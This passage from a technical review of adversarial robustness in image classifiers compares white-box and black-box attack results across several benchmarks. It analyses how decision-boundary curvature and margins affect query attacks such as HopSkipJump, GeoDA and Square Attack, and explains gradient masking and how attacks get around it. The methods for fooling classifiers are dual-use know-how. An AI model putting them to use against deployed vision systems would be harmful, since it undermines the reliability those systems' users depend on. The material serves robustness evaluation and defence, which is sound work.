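Djilani and colleagues suspect that the mixture is vulnerable because half of it resembles the attacker's ordinary substitutes. Another of their experiments, which repeated the attacks on four defended targets using adversarially trained substitutes, supports this. With ordinary substitutes, a simple transfer attack called MI-FGSM had fooled the mixture about four times as often as it fooled Swin-L (2.00% against 0.51%). With adversarially trained ones, it fooled the mixture less often than Swin-L (7.59% against 8.94%), so the mixture's relative weakness depended on which substitutes the attacker used.

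The same experiment is awkward for the idea of a proxy. Here is how BASES did on the four targets:

| Target | AutoAttack | BASES, ordinary substitutes | BASES, robust substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 2.36 | 11.95 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 1.16 | 12.02 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 1.26 | 12.55 |
| Mixture | 25.48 | 4.77 | 11.77 |

With robust substitutes, BASES succeeds about equally often against all four targets, although AutoAttack fools ResNet-18 twice as often as it fools the others. One of the substitutes, Swin-B, had the same kind of training as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, which probably explains why those two lost their advantage. Djilani and colleagues also measured how well the gradients of different models line up. Defended targets aligned better with defended substitutes than with ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. In the linear formula, the attacker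 needs fewer queries when the substitute is better aligned, even if the target's margins don't change.

Unlike BASES, MI-FGSM with robust substitutes still fooled ResNet-18 more often (12.44%) than any of the other three models. White-box robustness predicts resistance to attacks that use queries alone more reliably than resistance to attacks that begin with a substitute. The three ResNets also show this pattern, with AutoAttack's success rate falling steadily from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-50-2. None of the ten pure transfer attacks shows the same decline. Of all 14 black-box attacks, only Square Attack, SignFlip and TREMBA do, and all three use queries.

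### Sixteen classifiers, one of them extreme

Maho and colleagues tested 16 publicly available classifiers, most of them undefended, on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used BP as the white-box attack, a gradient method that quickly finds an adversarial image and then reduces the perturbation. They used SurFree as the black-box attack, a decision-based method that needs no substitute model. They chose SurFree over three other attacks because it reached the smallest perturbations. It stopped improving after about 3,000 queries on the network used for that comparison, and they set the limit at 5,000.

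Their measure, the half-distortion, rests on a regularity in the data. When they plotted a model's accuracy $\eta$ against the size $D$ of the perturbation, the curve was close to an exponential:

$$\eta(D) = \eta(0)\, e^{-\lambda D}, \qquad D_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

The fit explained 99% of the variation on average, so a single number describes the whole curve, much as a half-life describes radioactive decay. $D$ is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Changing one pixel value in a hundred by a single step gives a $D$ of 0.10.

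The table lists the models from the largest white-box half-distortion to the smallest. The last column divides the query figure by the white-box figure.

| Model | White-box | Query | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 2.56 | 9.88 | 4 |
| EfficientNet AdvProp | 0.31 | 4.35 | 14 |
| AlexNet | 0.19 | 2.17 | 11 |
| EfficientNet NoisyStudent | 0.19 | 2.37 | 12 |
| EfficientNet | 0.17 | 3.56 | 21 |
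| ResNet-50 (timm) | 0.15 | 4.35 | 29 |
| EfficientNet EdgeTPU Small | 0.15 | 3.16 | 21 |
| ReXNet 200 | 0.14 | 3.89 | 28 |
| CSPResNeXt50 | 0.13 | 4.48 | 34 |
| SEResNeXt50 | 0.12 | 5.01 | 42 |
| MixNet Large | 0.12 | 2.96 | 25 |
| RegNetY 032 | 0.11 | 4.94 | 45 |
| ResNet-50 (torchvision) | 0.10 | 2.77 | 28 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.09 | 2.90 | 32 |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 2.44 | 27 |
| DualPathNetworks 68b | 0.08 | 3.82 | 48 |

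(Timm and torchvision are two software libraries that distribute the same architecture with different training. AdvProp uses adversarial images in training, mainly to raise accuracy on ordinary ones.)

From a plot of these values, Maho and colleagues report a negative correlation, with some exceptions. They give no coefficient. Over all 16 models the Pearson correlation is in fact strongly positive, and it collapses when a single model is left out:

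| Models included | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Without the adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Without EfficientNet AdvProp as well | −0.22 | −0.16 |

The collapse follows from how Pearson correlation is calculated. It multiplies each model's distances from the average on the two measures, adds up the products, and scales the total. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is 2.27 above the average on the white-box measure and 5.94 above it on the query measure, so its product is about 13.5, which is 93% of the 14.4 total for all 16 models. The rank correlation, which doesn't depend on how far ahead that model is, stays close to zero.

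The negative correlation is also fragile. AlexNet and EfficientNet NoisyStudent are among the most robust undefended models under white-box attack, but they are the two easiest to fool with queries. Without them, the correlation among the remaining 12 models is 0.27. With all 14, it is −0.22, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.67 to 0.35. The data therefore don't establish a negative relation between the two measures among ordinary classifiers. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate positive relation, but they do rule out a correlation as strong as that between AutoAttack and Square Attack.

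The two measures still rank some pairs of models in opposite orders, and rounding can't explain the differences. For example, AlexNet withstands about 1.6 times as much change as SEResNeXt50 by the white-box measure, but SEResNeXt50 withstands 2.3 times as much as AlexNet by the query measure.

The three ResNet-50 models, by contrast, come out in the same order on both measures. The timm version is about 1.5 times as robust as the torchvision version on each. The adversarially trained version is more robust than both. Fooling it takes a perturbation about 26 times as large as fooling the torchvision version under white-box attack, but only 3.6 times as large under query attack. With only three models, this is weak evidence that the two measures agree better when the architecture is the same. The EfficientNet family gives only partial support, since NoisyStudent is more robust than the plain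 version on one measure and less robust on the other.

### Why one benchmark agrees and the other does not

The ratio in the last column is a rough gauge of the slack in the query attack, that is, of how much further than necessary it ends up from the original image. If the ratio were the same for every model, the two half-distortions would rank the models identically. Among the 14 models left after removing the two that saw adversarial images in training, the white-box figure varies by a factor of 2.4 and the ratio by a factor of more than 4. Differences in slack swamp the differences in margin. (Maho and colleagues attribute the divergence to the shape of the boundary, as opposed to its distance from the images.)

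The same gauge can be worked out for the defended models of Djilani and colleagues. Suppose that their accuracy also falls exponentially as the budget grows. Square Attack at the full budget then fools as many images as AutoAttack would at a smaller one, and the full budget exceeds the smaller one by the factor

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\ln(1 - s_{\text{AutoAttack}})}{\ln(1 - s_{\text{Square}})}$$

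where $s$ is each attack's success rate. For ResNet-18 the ratio is 3.1, for ConvNeXt-B it is 3.5, and the other five models are in between. The slack hardly varies, so the two attacks have to agree.

The calculation uses a curve that Maho and colleagues fitted mostly to undefended models with a different norm, so the exact values are not very reliable. But the ratios range from 3.1 to 3.5 in one benchmark and from 4 to 48 in the other, and that difference in spread is too large to be an artefact of the borrowed curve. The ratio of 4 is for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the only model in the second benchmark that resembles those in the first.

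The benchmarks differ in both the models tested and the attack used, and either could explain their different results. One tested only adversarially trained models with Square Attack, which uses the model's scores. The other tested mostly ordinary models with SurFree, which uses only labels. SignFlip also uses only labels, but its correlation with AutoAttack was as high as Square Attack's, which suggests that how the models were trained matters more. Testing ordinary models with Square Attack at very small query budgets would settle the question.

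Both headline correlations also come from a gap between two groups of models. In one benchmark, the gap separates a single adversarially trained network from 15 others, and in the other, three older defended networks from four newer ones. With such a gap, a high coefficient was nearly guaranteed once one group did better on both measures. A stricter test would need models spread evenly over the range. The benchmark of defended models includes one model in the middle, a small vision transformer with an AutoAttack success rate of 34.76%, but its results for Square Attack and SignFlip appear only in a chart.

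### What happens with more queries

With enough queries, a black-box attack should do as well as a white-box attack, at least if it sees the model's scores. CIFAR-10 is a good place to check this because its images are small and, by the linear formula, the 20,000 queries that Dong and colleagues allowed are more than enough.

They tested eight models with BIM, a white-box attack very similar to PGD, and with several score-based attacks. One of these, $\mathcal{N}$ATTACK, learns a bell-shaped distribution of perturbed images around the original instead of estimating a gradient. A random draw from this distribution is likely to fool the model. The table gives the median smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that each attack found, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

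| Model | BIM (white-box) | $\mathcal{N}$ATTACK | NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDefense | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Convex | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| PGD adversarial training | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| TRADES | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.055 |
| ADP | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| JPEG compression | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| RSE | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.293 |

For the first five models, the distances found by $\mathcal{N}$ATTACK and the white-box attack agree to three decimal places. NES is less efficient, and the adversarial examples it finds are 1.5 to 2 times as far away, but it ranks the models in the same order. These models include an ordinary network, two adversarially trained ones and Convex, whose training provides a robustness certificate. DeepDefense is as fragile as the ordinary network by either measure.

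The last three models, which work differently, are the JPEG defence, ADP (an ensemble of networks) and RSE, which adds random noise inside the network and so gives unreliable replies to queries. For JPEG and ADP, the query attack found adversarial examples closer to the original image than the white-box attack did. For RSE, its examples were much further away. At the fixed budget of 8/255, the correlation between accuracy under BIM and accuracy under NES is 0.84 across all eight models and 0.99 without RSE.

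On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues found that an adversarially trained model with feature denoising was clearly the most robust to white-box attacks, but two defences that randomize their input kept the highest accuracy against query attacks in most cases.

The five ordinary cases are the best direct evidence that query attacks and white-box attacks can measure the same thing. This evidence covers only attacks that used the model's scores and had more than six queries for every value in the image. SurFree used only labels and had one query for every 30 values, which left far more room for slack and for the slack to differ between models.

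Dong and colleagues' curves of accuracy against the number of queries are closer to a literal measure of query cost. Such a curve can show how many queries it takes to halve a model's accuracy, but for the most robust models, 20,000 are not enough. $\mathcal{N}$ATTACK reduces the accuracy of the network with PGD adversarial training from 87.3% on unaltered images to 48.6%, and that of TRADES from 84.9% to 55.8%.

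More queries would probably not help much, because BIM leaves these two models with 48.3% and 56.8% accuracy. The remaining images seem to have margins wider than the budget. A literal query count is therefore uninformative about the models that matter most to a defender, because it covers only the minority of images close to the boundary.

### Query counts themselves

None of these benchmarks reports both query counts and AutoAttack scores for the same models. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) has the fullest set of counts, giving the success rate and the average and median number of queries for each of 29 query attacks. It does not report AutoAttack scores, but it compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with adversarially trained ResNet-type networks.

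In that comparison, the attacker had to make the model output one particular wrong label, using an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of at most 0.03 and at most 100,000 queries. Zheng and colleagues report that attacks on the adversarially trained models took about as many queries as attacks on the ordinary one but succeeded considerably less often.

These averages cover only successful attacks, so, as in the linear example, they can stay the same while margins widen. The fall in the success rate indicates that this has happened. The averages therefore don't show that adversarial training makes a model more robust without raising the number of queries an attack needs. If failed attacks were counted at the query limit of 100,000, the average would rise much more for the defended models than for the ordinary one.

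The size of the effect depended on the attack. MCG, which uses substitute models as well as queries, was only 10% to 15% less successful against the defended networks than against the ordinary one. RayS and SFA, two label-only attacks based on random search, kept success rates above 70% throughout. Two others, OPT and Sign-OPT, often failed to fool a defended model on even one image.

Those success rates are much higher than the ones Djilani and colleagues found, where no black-box attack reached 17% against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at the standard perturbation budget. Here the budget was about twice as large, and the query limit was a hundred times their limit for Square Attack. One of the defended networks was also trained to resist only very small changes, of 1/255. A claim about how well a defended model resists query attacks means little unless it includes all three settings.

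Zheng and colleagues also compared five ordinary architectures, dividing the average number of queries by the success rate to combine the two in one number. For most attacks, ConvNeXt-T and the transformer ViT-B/16 had higher ratios than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, so they were harder to fool. The ratio penalizes failures, but less than counting each one at the query limit would. With a limit of 10,000, an attack that succeeds half the time after 1,000 queries has a ratio of 2,000, but it actually uses 5,500 queries per image on average.

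White-box accuracy at a conventional budget could not have predicted that ranking. Zheng and colleagues separately tested 12 ordinary networks, including ResNets, ConvNeXts and vision transformers, and found that none could resist white-box attacks. When every model scores close to zero, the scores can't be used to predict which one will take more queries. This is a practical reason to compare ordinary models by the smallest perturbation that fools them, as Maho and colleagues did, and to reserve accuracy at a fixed budget for defended models.

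BlackboxBench's public leaderboard also includes transfer attacks on CIFAR-10. In one setting, attacks prepared on a VGG-19 fooled an ordinary WideResNet on 48% to 92% of images, depending on the attack, but fooled an adversarially trained WideResNet of the same size on only 4% to 5%. These results don't measure how many queries an attack needs, but the gap is as wide as the one for TREMBA on ImageNet.

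Within a single model, Zheng and colleagues found that images farther from a decision boundary were harder to attack, as the geometry predicts. They ran all their query attacks against an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same 1,000 images, and some images took many queries or defeated the attack regardless of the method. Plots of the surrounding decision regions showed these hard images far from any boundary and the easy ones close to several. However, the plots are two-dimensional slices of a space with about 150,000 dimensions, so the nearest boundary point may lie outside the slice. Measuring each image's margin with a white-box attack and correlating it with the query count would test the relation quantitatively.

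## Does a flatter decision boundary make query attacks cheaper?

Adversarial training widens a model's margins and flattens its decision boundary. Wider margins increase the number of queries an attack needs. A flat boundary should reduce that number, because the direction perpendicular to it is the same everywhere, so an attacker who has worked out that direction at one point can use it at others. There is evidence for both effects, but the wider margins matter more in the comparisons published so far. Models with flatter boundaries are still harder to fool, though by much less than white-box tests suggest.

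### How a label-only attack works

HopSkipJump starts with an image that the model misclassifies, such as the original mixed with enough random noise. The label changes somewhere on the straight line between this image and the original. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Chen and colleagues stop when the remaining segment is a fraction $d^{-3/2}$ of the line, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. Each query halves the segment, so the search takes about 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels.

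The attacker now has a point almost exactly on the boundary and needs the normal there, which is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. To estimate it, the attacker makes $B$ copies of the point, moves each a small distance $\delta$ in a random direction $u_b$, and queries them all. Let $\phi_b$ be 1 if the model misclassifies copy $b$ and −1 if it returns the original label. The estimate is

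$$v = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi_b\, u_b$$

Directions that lead into the misclassified region count as they are, and the others count in reverse. The parts that run parallel to the boundary mostly cancel, while the parts along the normal add up. For a flat boundary, the squared cosine of the angle between $v$ and the true normal is typically about

$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{B}{B + \pi d/2}$$

Averaging $B$ scores in the same way gives about $B/(B+d)$, so a label is roughly 64% as useful as a score. The information missing from labels therefore explains only a small part of the gap between label-only attacks and the linear query formula.

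HopSkipJump uses 100 copies in the first round and increases the count in proportion to the square root of the round number. On CIFAR-10, 100 labels give an estimate about 82° from the true normal, only slightly better than a random direction.

The attacker then steps from the boundary point along the estimated direction, which should lead into the misclassified region. If the new point has the original label, the attacker halves the step until the point is misclassified. Another binary search towards the original image finds a new boundary point, usually closer to that image than the last, and the cycle repeats.

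### Why curvature spoils the estimate

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary. A noisy copy therefore moves mostly along the boundary and only slightly towards either side. If the boundary bends by more than that slight movement, the copy's label depends on the bend rather than on whether the copy moved with or against the normal.

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. Let $K$ be the fastest rate at which the gradient of the score gap can change, divided by the length of that gradient. The curvature of the boundary is never more than $K$. For the average estimate over many repetitions,

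$$\cos\angle\big(\mathbb{E}[v],\ \text{normal}\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \tfrac{9}{8}\,(K \delta d)^2$$

HopSkipJump sets $\delta$ to $D/d$, where $D$ is the current distance from the original image, so the last term becomes $\tfrac{9}{8}(KD)^2$. The error bound therefore depends on curvature multiplied by distance. The systematic error is at most about 9° when $KD$ is 0.1, but the theorem guarantees nothing when $KD$ is 1.

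A smaller $\delta$ would reduce this error. But the binary search always leaves a small gap between the point and the boundary, and if $\delta$ is smaller than the gap, every copy gets the same label. The attacker can fix this with a few more queries, since each one halves the gap.

The change in the normal as the attacker moves has a larger effect on the number of queries. Moving a distance $s$ along a boundary of curvature $\kappa$ turns the normal by about $\kappa s$ radians, so estimates from earlier rounds become inaccurate. On a flat boundary the normal stays the same, so the attacker can combine the labels from every round.

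Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) observed that the decision boundaries of deep networks usually have small mean curvature near the data, and they designed the *GeoDA* attack to exploit this. GeoDA estimates the normal at a boundary point, then searches from the original image in the estimated direction. If the boundary is flat and the estimate has cosine $c$ with the true normal, the search reaches the boundary at a distance $\rho/c$, where $\rho$ is the margin. With 100 label queries on CIFAR-10, this distance is about seven times the margin.

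Now suppose the misclassified region is a ball. A search line 82° off target misses it unless the ball's radius is at least 97 times the margin. If the radius equals the margin, even a line 30° off target only grazes the ball. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) describes this failure in real attacks, where the search may never reach a narrow misclassified region.

They also ran two attacks against the same boundaries, which is a useful test because it holds the margin constant. Their attack CGBA searches along a semicircle whose diameter joins the original image to the current boundary point. An angle in a semicircle is a right angle, so if the boundary is flat, the semicircle crosses it at the point closest to the original image in the semicircle's plane. A variant, CGBA-H, adapts the search to curved boundaries.

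With 10,000 queries against an ordinary ResNet-50, the median $\ell_2$ perturbation in untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts, was 0.86 for CGBA and 0.91 for CGBA-H. In targeted attacks, which require one particular wrong label, the medians were 17.26 and 9.47. Plots for a few images show an almost flat boundary in the untargeted case and a sharply curved one, around a narrow region, in the targeted case. CGBA, which relies on flatness, thus did slightly better on the flat boundary but needed 82% more perturbation than CGBA-H on the curved one.

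The results with fewer queries also suggest that distance from the original image matters, as well as curvature. At 1,000 queries, when the attack was still far from the image, CGBA-H was slightly ahead even in the untargeted case (5.78 against 6.03).

### Robustness gain

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of a network's loss, the measure of error used in training. The decision boundary's curvature is harder to measure because no simple formula describes the boundary. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated it from labels alone by fitting circles to the boundary during an attack. Sun measured length in units of the current distance from the original image, so the estimate is curvature multiplied by distance, as in the bound for HopSkipJump.

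In targeted attacks on ImageNet, at distances between 30 and 40, this product was typically about 26 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and between 1.2 and 2.2 for three adversarially trained ones. The relation is looser among defended models, and of the three models trained for $\ell_2$ robustness on CIFAR-10, the most robust was not the flattest.

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, asked whether attackers benefit from this flatness. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one and defined the robustness gain as

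$$\text{robustness gain} = \frac{\ell_2 \text{ perturbation needed to fool the adversarially trained model}}{\ell_2 \text{ perturbation needed to fool the ordinary model}}$$

For the white-box measurement they used DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the label changes. The perturbation was 0.209 for the ordinary model and 3.618 for the adversarially trained one, about 17 times as large. They then ran HopSkipJump, GeoDA and the older Boundary Attack, which moves randomly along the boundary, on 300 ImageNet images that both models classified correctly. All three attacks needed larger perturbations for the adversarially trained model, but the increase was generally less than 17-fold. It grew as the attacker made more queries.

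For linear classifiers, the gain would be the same for any number of queries, because the factor $\sqrt{d/N}$ applies to both models and cancels. Rahmati and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps less when the attacker has less information, and attribute this to the flatter boundary.

The rise with queries is weak evidence for that explanation, because the limited range of pixel values would produce it too. With values between 0 and 1, no two images of this size can be more than 388 apart. If both boundaries were flat, a random direction would typically reach the boundary after a distance of about 81 on the ordinary model and about 1,400 on the adversarially trained one, which is far outside the space of possible images. An attack has to start from a valid image, so its starting distances on the two models cannot differ by a factor of 17. The gain therefore has to start low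 and rise as the attacks converge, whether or not one boundary is flatter.

The comparison between attacks is better evidence. On the ordinary model, GeoDA and HopSkipJump found perturbations of almost the same size. On the adversarially trained model, GeoDA found a much smaller one with the same number of queries, as expected if that model's boundary is flatter. The contrast may depend on the number of queries, though. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Reza and colleagues found that GeoDA's perturbation was much smaller than HopSkipJump's at 1,000 queries (8.41 against 13.42), about the same at 7,500 and larger at 20,000.

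DeepFool's iteration counts also suggest that the adversarially trained network stayed closer to linear than the ordinary one, over a distance 17 times as long. Over 1,000 images, DeepFool needed a median of two iterations on the adversarially trained network and four on the ordinary one, with maxima of 4 and 15. DeepFool uses the gradient directly, so the number of iterations depends on how far the network departs from a linear one along the way.

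The half-distortions of Maho and colleagues show the same pattern with different attacks. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a gain over the torchvision version of about 26 under white-box attack and 3.6 under query attack. In the units used for DeepFool, their white-box half-distortions are 0.15 for the torchvision model and 3.9 for the adversarially trained one. The two studies nearly agree about the adversarially trained model, so most of the difference between their white-box gains of 17 and 26 comes from the ordinary model.

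The margin, approximated by the white-box perturbation, grew by a factor of 26, while the slack ratio fell from 28 to 4, a factor of about 7. Dividing the first factor by the second gives the gain of 3.6.

Flatness may not account for all of the factor of 7. At 5,000 queries, attacks on ordinary models are still far from finished. Reza and colleagues found that SurFree, the attack used in that benchmark, reduced its median perturbation on an ordinary ResNet-50 from 2.65 at 5,000 queries to 0.97 at 20,000. A longer test would probably have given a higher gain.

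### Smoother models and Square Attack

A later study, *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2026), seems to suggest the opposite, as it found that smoother models resist query attacks better. Zimmer and Karame changed the smoothness through ordinary training settings, without adversarial training. The most important setting was the learning rate, the size of the steps used to adjust the weights in training. Earlier work had found that larger steps tend to lead to solutions where the loss is less sharply curved. In the extended version, Zimmer and Karame (2025) checked this on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The loss around the images was more sharply curved for networks trained at lower learning rates.

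Their theoretical argument uses a bound from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at an image, $c$ the increase in loss that produces a misclassification, $\sigma$ the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, and $u$ that direction. The smallest successful perturbation $\delta$ then satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma\,\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3} \;\le\; \|\delta\| \;\le\; \frac{c}{g \cdot u}$$

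The term $a = c/\|g\|$ is the margin the image would have if the loss were linear. The lower bound equals $a\,(1 - 2a\sigma/\|g\|)$. If $a\sigma/\|g\|$ is 0.1, the attacker needs a perturbation of at least 80% of $a$. If it is 0.5, the lower bound is zero.

Curvature appears only in the lower bound, so a more curved model has a weaker guarantee but not necessarily a smaller actual margin. The bound is on the distance to a misclassification, not on the number of queries, and that distance matters just as much for white-box attacks.

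For the experiments, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries. The transfer attack used ten substitute networks of various architectures. For a single network, the accuracy in percent was:

| Learning rate | No attack | Square Attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 13 | 48 |
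| 0.001 | 89 | 20 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 95 | 29 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 26 | 0 |

Raising the learning rate made models more resistant to query attacks but left them with almost no resistance to transfer attacks. In groups of three networks, each trained on a different third of the data, accuracy under Square Attack rose from 20% to 48% as the learning rate increased from 0.0001 to 0.1. Accuracy under transfer attack was 66% at a learning rate of 0.001 and 2% at the highest rates. Zimmer and Karame report these differences of 28 and 64 percentage points as improvements of "up to 28%" for queries and 64% for transfer.

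On ImageNet, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 increased accuracy under Square Attack from 12% to 34%. Accuracy without an attack also rose, from 47% to 69%, but this explains only some of the improvement, and not most of it, because accuracy under attack nearly doubled as a share of accuracy without an attack.

The relation isn't perfectly regular. Among five networks with the smaller MobileNetV2 architecture, accuracy under Square Attack peaked at 42% with a learning rate of 0.02 and fell to 34% at 0.1.

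The transfer result may depend on which substitutes the attacker uses. All ten used default training settings, including a learning rate of 0.1. The gradients of two networks trained at that rate had a median cosine similarity of about 0.25, but the median was close to 0 when one of the two was trained at a very low rate. An attacker might recover some of the lost success by training substitutes at a low learning rate, much as adversarially trained substitutes did better against defended models on ImageNet.

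### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies agree that the smoother model is harder to fool. In Rahmati and colleagues' experiments, every query attack needed a larger perturbation on the adversarially trained network. The attacker's advantage they describe is relative, because the flat boundary offsets only part of the difficulty added by the wide margin.

The attacks tested also work in different ways. GeoDA and HopSkipJump estimate the normal to the decision boundary, which is easier when the boundary is flat. Square Attack uses trial and error instead of estimating a normal, so it has less to gain from flatness.

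"Smooth" also has different meanings in the two studies. Rahmati and colleagues discuss the curvature of the decision boundary, while Zimmer and Karame measure the curvature of the loss. For example, multiplying all of a network's scores by ten changes the curvature of its loss but does not move the boundary.

Zimmer and Karame don't report margins, so their results can't show why the smoother networks did better. Wider margins are the most likely reason, because the paper's bound concerns margins. Even if all the margins were smaller than 8/255, so that a white-box attack would fool every network, differences between them could still affect the result, because a limit of 500 queries works like a smaller perturbation budget.

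Their comparison with adversarial training supports this reading. An adversarially trained network kept about 68% accuracy under Square Attack and 69% under transfer attack, while the best-tuned single network without adversarial training kept 30% and 51%. Adversarial training makes a network smoother, which by their argument should make transfer attacks more successful, but its much wider margins evidently outweighed that effect.

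A flatter model takes fewer queries to attack overall only if its slack shrinks by a larger factor than its margin grows. In the figures from Maho and colleagues, the slack shrank by a factor of 7 while the margin grew by a factor of 26. The linear formula predicts a perturbation that falls with the square root of the number of queries, so the wider margin multiplies the queries needed by roughly 650 and the smaller slack divides them by roughly 50. Attacking the adversarially trained model would therefore take about 13 times as many queries, though this is only a rough estimate because real attacks don't follow the formula exactly.

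Sun's experiments also suggest that the net effect favours the defender. To allow for differences in how fast the attack converged, Sun ran it for 30 iterations on robust CIFAR-10 models and 20 on the ordinary one, and for 60 and 40 on ImageNet. With the attack's standard settings, the extra iterations amount to about 80% more queries. But Sun chose the iteration counts in advance, so they don't measure how many queries the attack needs.

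### How to separate flatness from margin

Existing models would be enough for a direct test. An experimenter could measure each image's margin with a strong white-box attack, start HopSkipJump from a boundary point ten margins from the image, and count the queries it takes to get within two margins. On flat boundaries, this count would be about the same whatever the margin. If it were lower for the adversarially trained model, the difference would measure how much flatness helps the attacker after accounting for the wider margin.

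Using the same starting distance for both models would favour one of them. A distance of 80, for example, is about 380 times the margin of the ordinary ResNet-50 but only 22 times that of the adversarially trained one. Repeating the test with GeoDA and Square Attack would check whether flatness reduces the number of queries needed. If it does, GeoDA should benefit most and Square Attack least.

Another approach is to train models that differ in curvature but have similar margins. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a way to control curvature during training. If no layer of a network can increase the distance between two inputs, the network's curvature is at most the sum of its layers' curvature bounds. That sum is easy to compute, and training can penalize it.

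Such a penalty is likely to widen the margins too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalized the curvature of the loss and obtained models about as robust as those from adversarial training. The experimenter would therefore have to compare images whose measured margins are equal in both models. If the flatter model needed fewer queries on those images, flatness would be reducing the number of queries the attack needs. Matching images in the same way across networks trained at different learning rates would show whether wider margins explain their resistance to Square Attack.

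## What does it mean when a black-box attack beats a white-box one?

When a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the white-box test was too weak. Someone who holds a model's weights can ignore them and run any query attack, so the best white-box attack is always at least as strong as the best black-box one. If a query attack fools the model on more images than PGD does at the same perturbation budget, then PGD has missed some adversarial examples, and the robust accuracy it gave is too high. This happened with the JPEG defence that Dong and colleagues tested, which is weak against attackers with or without access to the model's weights.

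The usual cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients don't help an attacker find nearby adversarial examples. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, so a model's gradients can be somewhat misleading without being useless.

### How gradients stop being useful

A gradient can vanish because the model is too confident. Take a model with two classes and a single input value, and let $\delta$ be the change to that value. Suppose that the correct class's score leads the other by $200 - 20{,}000\,\delta$. The lead reaches zero at $\delta = 0.01$, well within a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. PGD normally tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, which here is $\log(1 + e^{-\text{lead}})$. At the original input, the slope of that loss is

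$$\frac{20{,}000}{1 + e^{200}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-83}$$

The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the slope to zero and PGD has no direction to move in. Yet a single query at $\delta = 0.031$ returns the wrong label. Dividing both scores by 100 changes no prediction, but the slope becomes $200/(1 + e^2)$, or about 24, and PGD works.

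Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Their improved version of PGD left the model with 79.67% accuracy when it used cross-entropy, against 81.30% without any attack. They then replaced the loss with one that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

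Here $z_y$ is the correct class's score, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the fraction unchanged. With a version of this loss aimed at each wrong class in turn, the accuracy fell to 41.16%. Such a defence can arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks for reading marks on ballots that became so confident during normal training that their gradients were zero.

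Gradients can also fail because part of the model isn't smooth. Rounding, which JPEG compression relies on, is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can get around this by computing the gradient with a smooth approximation of the rounding. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a defence called Hyperprior, which compresses and reconstructs each image before classifying it, did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used gradients from a smooth stand-in. Making every step smooth doesn't guarantee useful gradients, since *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong gradient masking in networks that are differentiable throughout.

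Randomness causes a different problem. If a model adds new noise on every run, each gradient points in a slightly different direction, and the attacker has to average many of them to find a useful one.

Training can also produce masking. A network trained against one attack can lower its loss by moving its boundary away from the images or by making only that attack fail, and the second is sometimes easier. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work by Li and colleagues that traced inflated scores for TRADES to masking caused by certain training settings.

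### RayS, an attack that uses only labels

Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, introduced a decision-based attack that never estimates a gradient. It looks only at directions in which every pixel value changes by the same amount, up or down. Write such a direction as a list of signs $s \in \{-1, 1\}^d$. The attack searches for the signs that minimize

$$r(s) = \min \{\, r > 0 \;:\; \text{the model misclassifies } x + r s \,\}$$

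Since every value changes by $r$, this radius is also the $\ell_\infty$ distance. Restricting the search this way loses little, because the adversarial images that PGD finds in $\ell_\infty$ mostly have this form.

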